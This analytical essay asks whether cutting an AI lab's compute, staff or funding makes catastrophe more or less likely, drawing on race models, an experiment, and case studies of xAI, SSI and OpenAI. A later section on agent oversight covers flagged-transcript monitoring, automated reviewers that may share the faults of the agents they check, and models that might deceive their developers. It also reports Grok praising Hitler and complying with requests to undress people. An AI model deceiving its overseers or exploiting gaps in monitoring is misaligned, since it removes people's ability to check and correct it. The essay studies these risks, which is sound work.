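If the leader loses 0.2, the two top labs tie and both drop all their precautions. If it loses 0.5, the former second lab leads by 0.3, and the chance of a disaster is 40 percent, lower than before the cut. In this model, the most dangerous cut to a leader is one just large enough to produce a close race. If all three labs lose 0.1, the winning score falls to 1.5, so the race is slower, but the lead stays at 0.2 and the risk at 60 percent.

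The model assumes that some team always builds the system, so it leaves out the benefit of a delay during which researchers learn something. It also assumes that all the teams are equally willing to take risks, so it does not matter which of them wins. Finally, it assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, so the distant follower is irrelevant. If every lab that reaches a dangerous level of capability can cause a disaster, a follower that arrives ten months later adds to the danger, and cutting its resources may be worthwhile. The results of Jensen and colleagues on discounts for a single lab also depend on whether only the winner or every such lab can cause a disaster.

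### Where the lost resources go

When a lab's resources are cut, its engineers find other jobs and its chip suppliers find other customers. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety lowers the risk that AGI is catastrophic. In their model, when more firms share the same total resources, they put more of the total into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

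This suggests that where a lab's lost resources go matters as much as the loss itself. If a lab closes and its chips go to two surviving rivals, fewer firms share the pool, which is safer in this model. The model implies more danger if the lab's staff leave to found two new labs with fresh investment, because more firms then share the pool. A boycott that weakens a lab without closing it leaves the number of firms unchanged, so we cannot tell from this result whether the boycott helps.

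In the model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk from AGI, once someone builds it, reverses at a critical number of firms. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, extra resources may make development safer when there are few firms, because each can spend on safety as well as speed. A cut to every firm would then lower *p* but raise *q*, as opponents of cutting fear, whereas in a crowded market it would lower both.

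Above the critical number, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would affect them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win. The weakness of one rival among many would do little to reassure such a firm.

Economists disagree, however, about whether more competitors make a race more dangerous. In an earlier model, Polborn (2025), one of the three economists, finds that the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and that adding more makes them less reckless. In equilibrium, all the players are equally active, and the most reckless one alone determines how much activity is possible. Weakening a careful lab would then change little as long as the reckless one remained. A
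 race model therefore supports a particular cut more strongly if its result also holds in other models.

### How much rivals slow down

Gan's model of three competing labs gives some idea of how rivals might respond, at least for labs that start out even. The labs compete for a commercial prize, and a head start of one year multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three, so each lab gets the full benefit of its own speed but bears only a third of the danger that this speed adds.

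Gan measures danger as total hazard, the sum of the monthly rates of catastrophe. A total of 0.12, for instance, means a risk of about 11 percent. A lab accepts one more month of delay only if that month lowers the industry's total hazard by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of labs, r is the discount rate (how much less a payoff is worth if it comes a month later), κ is how strongly a month's lead improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. Gan sets r at 0.0025, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5, so the threshold for three labs is about 0.083. If the labs decided together, no lab would gain a lead by hurrying, so they would accept the delay for a reduction of only 0.0025.

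In Gan's analysis, if one lab alone cuts its capability research from 50 to 10 percent of its compute, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 68 percent. If all three labs do this, the risk falls to 52 percent. If one lab nearly stops its capability research, its rivals reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent. If all three nearly stopped, the risk would fall to 6 percent, or 4 percent if they also gave a quarter of their compute to safety.

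So the rivals do relax, but not by much. On Gan's figures, the risk would fall to about 61 percent even if they didn't react, because one of the three sources of danger is almost gone. Their response lowers it by only another four points.

Rivals can also speed up. When one lab drops back, the others are more likely to win the prize. In a three-lab race, if one lab drops back slightly, the others slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what a lab keeps without it, and speed up if it is worth less. With four labs, the threshold is eight times. A lab that already expects a large prize gains proportionally less from a further lead. When the prize is smaller, the main effect on the remaining labs is that the race becomes more even, so a lead counts for more.

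Closing a lab would have a larger effect. In Gan's model, two racing labs put 11 percent of their compute into capability research and run a 53 percent risk, while four or five labs put in 95 percent and run an 81 percent risk. These figures assume that the industry's total danger at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of labs. The risk still rises with the number of labs when Gan fixes the danger per lab instead.

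These results offer some support for cutting one lab's resources, since the risk falls even though nobody restrains its rivals. But this part of the model fixes safety work at 5 percent of each lab's compute, so a weakened lab cannot abandon safety to catch up, which is what opponents of cutting expect it to do. Gan's figures therefore apply best to a lab that loses research compute under a rule that protects its safety team.

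### When tied labs pause

In the models so far, labs choose a strategy once and cannot reward or punish each other. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances steadily, at a fraction *g* of the firms' full speed. Both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits for good, but only if the more advanced firm goes above the level that safety knowledge can handle.

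A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. If both race, their profits therefore grow at α − β. If both keep pace with safety, profits grow at only *g* times that rate. Starting level with each other and with safety knowledge, both firms do at least as well by keeping pace as by racing if

λ ≥ (1 − g) × (α − β)

where λ is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing exactly as unattractive as it really is. For example, if racing makes profits grow by 10 percent a year and safety moves at half of full speed, pacing costs 5 percentage points of growth. Both firms then do better by pacing if racing carries a disaster risk above 5 percent a year.

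But firms may still race. Fudenberg and Koh mainly study equilibria in which firms respond only to current levels of capability and safety. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium of this type. When it is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. At intermediate levels, both are equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

Cutting one firm's resources can disrupt a pause of this kind. In the pacing equilibrium, tied firms pause together if they are not too far above safety. If a cut breaks the tie, the weaker firm always races until it catches up. This adds no danger by itself, because the danger depends only on the more advanced firm. The leader races to a chosen distance above safety, then waits for safety or its rival to catch up. The danger rises if the leader moves further above safety than it was before the cut. Once the firms are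 level, they can pause together again. In the model, both firms have the same top speed, so it does not cover a lab that loses too much compute to ever catch up.

In a companion paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a firm that stops developing its technology cannot restart. A firm whose rival never got started still continues until the extra profit no longer justifies the risk. In every equilibrium, the leading firm goes at least that far. Crippling one lab may remove the pressure on another, but the other lab still has its own reasons to continue.

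The race models also disagree about whether labs should know how well their rivals are doing. Armstrong and colleagues find the race safest when nobody knows anyone's capability. Fudenberg and Koh find that a delay before rivals can observe new capabilities makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger secret lead. The results differ because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond if they see a rival break the pause, while Armstrong's teams choose only once, so knowing that a rival is close only gives them a reason to take more risks.

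### An experiment on falling behind

The claim that a weakened lab will take more risks is partly about human behaviour. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested a similar claim in a two-player game. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

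In the game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), an Unsafe choice earned 2.4 points against a Safe opponent and 2.0 against an Unsafe one, while a Safe choice earned 1.0 and 0.6 respectively. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player in front then won 100 points, or each player won 50 if they were level. But a winner could lose everything, with a probability equal to the fraction of rounds in which they had played Unsafe multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. A player who finished behind faced no such risk.

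Under these rules, a tiny lead earns a large reward. If both players choose Safe for nine rounds, each gets 59 points. If one player chooses Unsafe once, that player wins by half a step. Even with a maximum risk of 60 percent, the winner can expect about 103 points, while the other player gets 8.6.

Fernández Domingos and Han planned to test whether people play more safely when the maximum risk is 90 rather than 60 percent, and whether a person's general attitude to risk predicts Unsafe choices. They found no evidence of either. They then looked for other patterns and found that the opponent's last move mattered most. If the opponent had just played Unsafe, the odds of an Unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high.

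Players who were behind also chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step further behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third, which would take someone from choosing Unsafe half the time to about 57 percent. But this estimate is barely statistically significant, and it isn't significant in a similar analysis that ignores players' first moves. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates point slightly the other way, with those further ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again. The paper's title therefore overstates its evidence.

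The experiment also differs from a cut because nobody lost any resources. Both players could always move equally fast, and a player who fell behind did so because of their own earlier choices. To find out whether a loss makes people reckless, researchers would need to take steps or speed away from randomly chosen players.

The danger was also different in the game, where an unsafe player lost points only if it won, and its choice didn't reduce anyone else's points. An AI catastrophe would hurt the losing labs and everybody else, which might make a struggling lab more cautious than a struggling player. But a lab's managers face investors, creditors and rivals for years, which may put them under much more pressure than a short game does. The result makes it more plausible that laggards take risks, although we can't use it to estimate how much safety work a lab would drop.

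When Pham and colleagues had seven AI models play the game, models with similar overall rates of Unsafe play reacted quite differently to being ahead or behind. A model could know the rules and still lose track of the game, so the results are a poor guide to how people or labs would behave.

### "Someone worse will do it"

In *When AI builds itself*, the AI lab Anthropic writes that slower development would probably be good if it gave people more time to prepare, but that a slowdown "could leave everyone less safe" if it only let the least cautious developers catch up. Anthropic thinks a pause by one lab would mostly change which lab is in front.

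This reasoning has affected Anthropic's policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the lab dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Similarly, the leader's safety in *Racing to the Precipice* depends on its lead. If Anthropic follows the policy, it would not pause if a cut made it lose its significant lead, but a cut to its nearest rival would make a pause more likely.

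Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. That would require well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and someone would have to decide when the pause starts and ends. Checking compliance would be difficult because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos.

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and he answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better but doubted that anyone could enforce it. Fudenberg and Koh report that Hassabis, Sam Altman and Elon Musk soon backed Amodei's call in September for the industry to slow down, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the US government to back an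 international effort to develop the necessary tools. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the companies already ahead.

The labs are right that coordinated restraint would achieve much more than restraint by one of them. In Gan's model, however, a lab that nearly stops its capability research still delivers 27 percent of the benefit of a common rule, which does not support the stronger claim that one lab's restraint achieves almost nothing. Labs can also pause some work despite competition, as both OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026 without waiting for their rivals.

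A more basic problem is that any lab can argue that "someone worse will do it." If each of three labs believes that its own system would have a 20 percent chance of being misaligned and its rivals' systems a 30 percent chance, each has a reason to grow as fast as possible, but they cannot all be right. An outsider would want evidence that a particular lab is more careful, such as what it has given up for safety or what independent assessors have found. Without that evidence, the argument can excuse any amount of growth by any lab, including the one everyone else is worried about.

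The argument also treats what rivals do as fixed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the reasoning behind it, for nations, as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0, so racing is better whatever the other side does. They accept that racing may be justified if the other side is certain to race, but object that such certainty is implausible and that each side can influence what the other does. Labs can influence each other too. A lab that raises billions to stay ahead of a rival gives the rival's investors a reason to spend more. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a lab that credibly commits to moving more slowly should lead its competitors to slow down as well.

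Even so, the argument is sometimes correct. Suppose the leader is the careful lab, with a *q* of 0.2, and a rival with a *q* of 0.3 is close behind. A cut that puts the rival in front might lower *p* only from 0.6 to 0.58 while raising *q* to 0.3, so the risk rises from 0.12 to about 0.17. If the less careful lab leads instead, the same cut to the leader lowers the risk from 0.18 to about 0.12. Someone who takes the argument seriously should therefore want to protect a careful leader's position but be willing to see a less careful leader lose its resources.

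## A small staff with a large amount of compute

Some cuts shrink a lab's staff but not its compute. Opponents of cutting worry most about this case, because a small team with a great deal of compute might build a powerful system that nobody at the lab has had time to understand.

### Staff per chip

The staff-to-compute ratio is the number of people at a lab divided by the compute it uses. A lab with 2,000 staff and a million chips has 2 people per 1,000 chips. If nine out of ten staff leave and the chips stay, the ratio falls to 0.2. A lab with 200 staff and 100,000 chips has equally few people, but its ratio is 2. A lab with a low ratio isn't necessarily poor, since its founders may prefer a small staff while investors give it billions.

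The ratio of staff to compute is hard to compare across labs. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry, warns that published staff counts cover different things. OpenAI's total includes support staff whose counterparts at Google may not count as AI staff, and labs outsource different amounts of work. Headcounts also don't show how many people understand what the models are doing and can stop them, which is the number that matters for safety.

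A compute cap raises the ratio of staff to compute, while resignations lower it. A loss of income could also lower it, because a lab can dismiss staff within weeks but may have signed chip contracts that last for years. Suppose a lab spends 60 units of money on chips it cannot return, 30 on staff and 10 on everything else. If its income falls by 15 and nobody will lend to it, it may dismiss half its staff while keeping all its chips, which would halve the ratio. The lab can avoid this if its contracts allow it to rent out spare chips.

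### The argument from less understanding

Opponents of cutting can argue as follows:

1. With more compute, a team can reach a given capability with less understanding.
2. Making a system safe takes understanding, which requires human judgement and time to read.
3. A lab with few people for its compute therefore leaves more of what its systems do unchecked.
4. So a cut that removes people but leaves compute makes a powerful system more likely to be misaligned.

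Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, joked that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. He called this "Moore's Law of Mad Science", after the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. The serious point is that cheap computing lets developers find by trial and error what they would once have had to work out.

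In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that better hardware can partly make up for worse software, so it lowers the skill a programmer needs. It also favours brute-force methods such as genetic algorithms. A genetic algorithm generates many candidate designs, tests them, discards the bad ones, varies the rest and repeats the process. The programmer needs a test of success and a lot of compute, but doesn't need to know why the winning design works. Bostrom worries that such methods could produce untidy systems that are harder to control than carefully engineered ones. Faster hardware would also bring powerful AI sooner, leaving less time for safety work.

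Much of modern AI research resembles this. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says most progress is incremental, with researchers making something bigger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. It thinks large-scale progress depends mostly on how many experiments a lab can run and how quickly. People are still better than AI at choosing which problems matter, deciding which results to trust and recognising a dead end. A lab needs the same skills to tell whether a strange result is a harmless bug or a sign that the model has hidden aims.

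But Yudkowsky and Bostrom argue only that a team of given skill becomes more dangerous when it gets more compute. Neither compares a large staff with a small one, so their argument doesn't show that a lab with a given amount of compute becomes more dangerous when it loses people. Those people were also doing capability research, so the powerful system may arrive later without them. Halving a lab's staff raises compute per person as much as doubling its compute does, but doubling the compute speeds up capability research.

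The first premise also conflates understanding how to train a model efficiently with understanding what the model is aiming at. A shortage of compute may force engineers to learn a lot about efficient training, as those at the Chinese lab DeepSeek must have done to get a strong model out of few chips, but they may still have no idea whether their model would deceive them.

### What small teams may do better

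A small team is easier to coordinate. A team of 200 has 19,900 possible pairs of people, and a team of 2,000 has about 2 million. On a team of 200, a safety researcher who finds something alarming can probably speak to whoever runs the training, whereas in a large lab the warning may pass through several managers who have deadlines to meet.

Small teams may also keep secrets better, which matters if a stolen model or method would help a less careful rival. But secrecy hides bad practice too. Much of what the public knows about safety at AI labs comes from former employees, and a lab with fewer employees has fewer potential whistleblowers. Chan and colleagues argue that if AI replaces most researchers, a handful of people with few checks on them could end up deciding whether to develop and release dangerous systems.

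A lab with few wages to pay can more easily refuse to release a product. Its staff then don't have to handle customers' complaints, and it has no sales to protect when it wants to pause. But not releasing a product doesn't necessarily slow the lab down, because it can use the chips that would have served customers for capability research.

The strongest objection to the argument is that labs have large staffs mostly because they do capability research and sell products. If a lab lays off 1,000 people and 50 of them worked on safety, it also loses 950 people who did other work. Counting only the lost safety work would make almost any layoff look dangerous.

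### Four imaginary labs

The table shows what each side would predict for four labs that differ only in chips and staff.

| Lab | Chips | Staff | Staff per 1,000 chips | Supporters of cuts expect | Opponents of cuts expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 2 | The most danger, because it advances fastest | Serious danger, but many people looking for faults |
| Chip-heavy | 1,000,000 | 200 | 0.2 | Less danger than at the large lab, because it has fewer researchers | The most danger, because it is capable and mostly unchecked |
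| Staff-heavy | 100,000 | 2,000 | 20 | Some danger, because the staff may find better methods | The least danger, because its models are weaker and people can study them |
| Small | 100,000 | 200 | 2 | The least danger, because it advances slowest | More danger than at the staff-heavy lab, because fewer people check its models |

Both sides would rather a lab had 100,000 chips than a million if its staff stayed the same. This suggests that the argument about small teams supports some cuts in compute. An opponent of these cuts might still object that safety researchers need many of the chips for their experiments, or that a rival would get the chips.

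The two sides disagree about the effect of cutting staff. Suppose that for the large lab *p* is 0.6 and *q* is 0.2, as in the earlier example, so the risk is 0.12. If the lab keeps its compute but loses nine tenths of its staff, and this doubles *q* to 0.4, *p* must fall to 0.3 for the risk to stay the same. The cut lowers the risk if *p* falls below 0.3, as supporters of cuts expect, and raises it if *p* stays above 0.3.

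A fair test would need real labs that differ in staff and chips but in little else. xAI and Safe Superintelligence Inc. come closest to having a small staff and many chips, but they also have very different owners, purposes and products.

### xAI

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 to compete with labs that had started several years earlier. His rocket company, SpaceX, bought it in February 2026, and it is now called SpaceXAI. Its main product is the chatbot Grok, which also answers users on Musk's social network, X.

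The lab built data centres very quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the lab's first, Colossus 1, grew from the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in September 2024 to 200,000 in February 2025. A second site in Memphis, described in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), had about 239 megawatts of power for its computers in October 2025 and 946 megawatts by June 2026. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked Colossus 2 second, behind an Anthropic and Amazon site with about 1,037 megawatts. These estimates can easily be wrong by a quarter or more.

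xAI has less compute for itself than the power of these sites suggests, because Anthropic uses Colossus 1, and both Anthropic and the software company Cursor use Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 xAI was using the equivalent of 615,000 H100 chips, compared with about 1.74 million for OpenAI and 1.19 million for Anthropic. xAI's total was the smallest of the five labs compared, but it was still an enormous amount of compute.

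xAI's safety team seems to have been very small. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* (Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin) cites two people who said that the team responsible for preventing major harms, such as users building cyberweapons, had just two or three members for most of 2025. OpenAI and other rivals had dozens on similar teams. The South Korean newspaper Herald Business, citing a report in The Information, says the team had about six members late in 2025 and has shrunk since. All these numbers come from unnamed sources.

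xAI had two to six safety specialists and the equivalent of about 100,000 to 300,000 H100 chips for each of them. If "dozens" at OpenAI meant 36 people, OpenAI had about 48,000 for each. On that guess, xAI had about two to six times as much compute per safety specialist.

That doesn't show that xAI as a whole had few people for its compute. It had hundreds of "AI tutors", who label Grok's answers to improve them, and X had its own safety teams. But xAI's research staff later shrank. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reports that half of the founding team had left by February 2026. *The SpaceXAI Exodus* (Wayt) reports that more than 50 researchers and engineers working on Grok then left in the months after SpaceX took over, and that all the other co-founders have gone too. The Information's *Elon Musk's AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team* reports about 60 more dismissals from the image and video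 team. SpaceX meanwhile began renting out some of its chips, as one would expect if a lab can't make good use of a million chips without the people to run experiments on them.

Grok's two best-known failures came in July 2025 and January 2026. On 8 July its account on X praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The next day xAI launched a new model, Grok 4, without the safety report that competitors usually publish. On 12 July the lab apologised for the posts and said a code change had given Grok outdated instructions for about 16 hours, which led it to echo extremist posts. Fortune (2025) reported that Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said the lab had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results.

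Users had been asking Grok to undress people in photographs since at least spring 2025. In December xAI built its image-editing tools into X, and such images spread much faster and more widely. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors and that Grok refuses illegal requests, although people could sometimes get around this.

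These outputs are evidence of how much care the company took, not of catastrophic misalignment. In January Grok was mostly doing what its users asked. Siddiqui and colleagues report that xAI had deliberately loosened its limits on sexual material while Musk pressed staff to increase the time people spent with the chatbot. One worker estimated that Grok had been complying with about 90 percent of requests to undress someone. The July posts are closer to misalignment, since xAI presumably did not want its product to praise Hitler, but bad instructions are enough to explain them without supposing that the model had a hidden aim.

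It is also unclear whether more staff would have helped. Safety workers at X repeatedly warned managers that the tools could produce illegal images. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) covers a lawsuit in which Devin Kim, a former engineer, claims that xAI fired him in September 2025 before he could present his safety concerns to its leaders. New Mexico's lawsuit against Musk and his companies also alleges that warnings were ignored, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026). The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* quotes a former employee who said that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship. No court has ruled on these claims as far as the reports show, and former employees may have grievances. But if the claims are true, managers might also have ignored warnings from a larger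 safety team.

Lack of money doesn't explain the failures either. xAI raised $20 billion in January, $5 billion more than it had sought, while the images were spreading (Fortune, 2026). The following month Musk told staff that "what matters is velocity and acceleration" and reorganised the lab into four areas, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026). The areas cover products, coding and digital agents, and none is devoted to safety.

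Some details do support the worry that xAI had too few staff. Safety workers at X had trouble finding out which team at xAI to contact, so the lab's small size did not make it easy to coordinate with. A few senior people were responsible for product safety, AI safety and model behaviour, and three of them announced their departures in early December, just before the worst of the image scandal. A larger team could have lost three people without losing so much of its leadership. xAI has since advertised for more safety staff, and Deutscher (2026) reports in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* that a September release brought improvements.

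### Safe Superintelligence Inc.

Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) is a small, rich lab with the opposite reputation. Ilya Sutskever, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The founders said the lab's only goal and product would be a safe superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people. They also said its business model would protect safety work from short-term commercial pressure.

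SSI had about 20 employees in early 2025, according to press reports, and had raised about $3 billion by that April, or $150 million per employee. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by June 2026 and had about 5,300 employees, or around $27 million per employee. Funding is only a rough guide to compute, and SSI has not said how many chips it uses. But in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever said that the larger labs use much of their compute to serve customers, so SSI's disadvantage in research compute is smaller than it looks.

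Supporters of labs with a small staff and a large amount of compute picture a team that can ignore customers, has no quarterly sales target, and has founders who say they care about safety above all. Opponents of cutting labs' resources may have reason to fear the same lab, since almost all its resources can go to research and very few people can check the result. The staff-to-compute ratio is the same in both descriptions, so it can't be used to determine which is correct.

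Outsiders have little other evidence about SSI, which by the end of 2025 had released no product and published little research. Its lack of public failures is weak evidence of safety, because a lab that has released nothing cannot have an accident like Grok's. In the same interview, Sutskever said he now placed more importance on releasing AI gradually, so that people could see what it can do. Others could then find faults that 20 people had missed, but gradual release would also bring back some of the commercial pressure SSI set out to avoid.

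### When AI agents do the work

Tony Wu, one of xAI's founders, said when he left in February 2026 that "a small team armed with AIs can move mountains", according to the website VibeCodeHQ. If he is right, it may become normal for labs to have few staff relative to their compute, and losing staff will slow a lab less than it used to.

A simple formula shows why. Suppose the pace of capability research is proportional to

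compute^a × staff^b

where *b* measures how much the pace depends on people. If *b* is 0.5, a lab that loses nine tenths of its staff works at 32 percent of its old pace, and an 18-month project takes 57 months. If agents do most of the work and *b* is only 0.1, the lab keeps 79 percent of its pace and finishes in 23 months. (Both values of *b* are invented.) In the first case, the loss of staff could easily halve the chance of a powerful system by a given date, which was the break-even point for the chip-heavy lab. In the second it probably wouldn't.

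Anthropic's figures suggest that *b* is falling. By May 2026 its Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the code that went into its products and systems, and the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this overstates the gain, since writing more code doesn't necessarily mean making more progress. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median answer was that AI let people produce about four times as much, which the lab also thinks was somewhat too high. It expects that companies with 100 people will increasingly be able to do the work of 1,000.

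In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Even if it is accurate, people led about three quarters of the work, so a lab that lost most of its researchers would still slow down considerably.

Cutting staff does not reduce the work of checking the agents. The table shows what would happen if Anthropic's staff fell by 90% while the roughly 30,000 agents on its main internal platform kept working as before.

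| | 5,300 staff | 530 staff |
|---|---|---|
| Agents running at once, per person | about 6 | about 57 |
| Agent actions per person per month | about 190,000 | about 1.9 million |
| Flagged transcripts per person per week | about 19 | about 190 |

If each flagged transcript takes ten minutes to read, reading them all would take each employee about three hours a week at present. With a tenth of the staff, it would take nearly 32 hours, leaving little time for other work. The people who oversee agents would have even more to read in both cases, because the 5,300 employees include lawyers, salespeople and others who do not supervise research.

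The amount of agent-led work per person could also rise much more than tenfold if agents take over the work of the people who left. If Anthropic's total research is 100 units, Claude leads 26 and people lead 74. A tenth of the staff could lead about 7. To keep the total at 100, Claude would have to lead about 93, and each remaining person would be responsible for roughly 36 times as much Claude-led work as before. Today's models may not be able to lead that much, but a lab that had lost most of its researchers and kept its chips would have a strong incentive to try it.

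Chan and colleagues define the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight a lab's research needs and how much it gets. This is a better measure of the danger than the number of agents per person. Agents widen the gap when they produce more experiments and code than people can review, or when researchers no longer know the code well enough to spot mistakes. Agents can also narrow the gap, because they leave detailed logs, can be monitored continuously in ways that human employees would not accept, and free people from routine tasks. Managers decide whether that free time goes to checking or to more capability research.

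The automatic checks are useful but miss a lot. Anthropic looked back at bugs that had caused failures on its website and found that a Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of them, which is impressive given that skilled engineers had overlooked them all. Human review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Decoder, so a lab with fewer people must either slow down or review less.

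Anthropic's practice shows that having staff is different from using them for oversight. People there read only about 50 of the flagged transcripts each week, which would take one person about a day at ten minutes each. A lab with 530 employees could easily do the same, and by this measure it would look no worse supervised than Anthropic. Losing staff would do more harm if the lab needed many experts at once to respond to an alarm, or if the automated reviewers shared the faults of the agents they were checking.

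Cutting a lab's compute but not its staff reduces the burden of oversight on each employee. If Anthropic lost half the compute it uses for agents, it could run only about 15,000 of them, so each employee would oversee about three instead of six.

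## When safety-minded staff, customers and investors withdraw

A lab loses resources when staff resign, customers cancel and backers stop paying, and many of them leave because they are worried about what the lab is doing. When the people who care most about safety are the most likely to leave, this selective withdrawal changes who is left at the lab as well as the resources it has.

Suppose a lab has 1,000 staff, 50 of whom are safety-minded, and 25 of those 50 resign. The lab has lost 2.5 percent of its staff but half of its safety-minded staff. If *p* also falls by 2.5 percent, from 0.6 to 0.585, *q* can rise only from 0.20 to about 0.205 before the risk goes up. A random layoff of 25 people would slow the lab about as much and cost it only one or two of the 50. And if the lab fills the empty posts from a pool in which one applicant in twenty is safety-minded, it ends up with 1,000 staff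 again, about 26 of them safety-minded. (These numbers are invented.)

The argument that withdrawal backfires has three premises:

1. The people who withdraw are more careful than those who replace them.
2. Replacements are available.
3. The people who withdraw had influence over what the lab did.
4. Therefore, withdrawal leaves the lab about as capable as before and less careful.

If the second premise is false, the lab shrinks, and the withdrawal slows it down as other cuts do. If the third is false, the lab was already ignoring these people, so their departure makes it only a little less safe.

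### Musk's money and OpenAI's turn to investors

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and Elon Musk was its biggest financial backer. He testified that he gave it about $38 million in quarterly donations and office rent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). That is under 30 percent of the $133.2 million in charitable contributions that OpenAI (2025), in a court filing, says it received between 2016 and 2020. In 2017 the founders fell out over control of the lab. By Sam Altman's account in The Mendocino Voice (2026), Musk then cut off his donations of $5 million a quarter, leaving OpenAI close to running out of money. Musk left the board in February 2018. The remaining directors approved a for-profit subsidiary, and in July 2019 OpenAI announced a $1 billion investment from Microsoft.

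OpenAI's plan for a for-profit came before Musk's withdrawal, which complicates the account of a worried donor being replaced by a large company. Michigan Public (2026) reports that by 2017 the founders already believed they needed a for-profit to raise money and attract researchers. Altman testified that Musk accepted the idea and wanted a majority of the shares. Musk later tried to fold the lab into his car company, Tesla. If he had stayed and got his way, OpenAI would probably have become a commercial lab anyway, with a different owner.

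The main reason for the turn was the price of compute. After OpenAI's software beat a top player of the video game Dota 2 in 2017, the founders concluded that they could get much further with much bigger computers, and they expected to lose to Google without them. AM 870 The Answer's *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (2026) quotes a 2018 email in which Musk told the others that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." His donations came to $20 million a year. Microsoft invested because it was looking for a way to compete with Google in AI research.

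Most of this comes from a lawsuit in which Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of betraying the charity, so the witnesses had a lot at stake. Several former colleagues testified that Altman had misled or deceived them. Musk's lawyer argued that philanthropists could have paid for the lab, pointing out that Stanford University had raised $3 billion. Altman replied that he could not have raised $200 billion for a nonprofit that way. The trial did not settle the matter, because the jury found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late and the judge dismissed his claims on that ground (Los Angeles Times, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud*, 2026).

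Musk's departure fits the first premise badly. Altman says Musk left because he lost confidence in the lab, and Quartz (2026) describes a December 2018 email in which Musk gave OpenAI a zero percent chance of mattering against Google's DeepMind unless it changed completely, which is a commercial worry. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reports Altman's testimony that the exit also raised the morale of employees who disliked Musk's "hardcore" approach. Altman is not a neutral judge of this, but Musk's later record at xAI gives little reason to think he was OpenAI's most careful founder.

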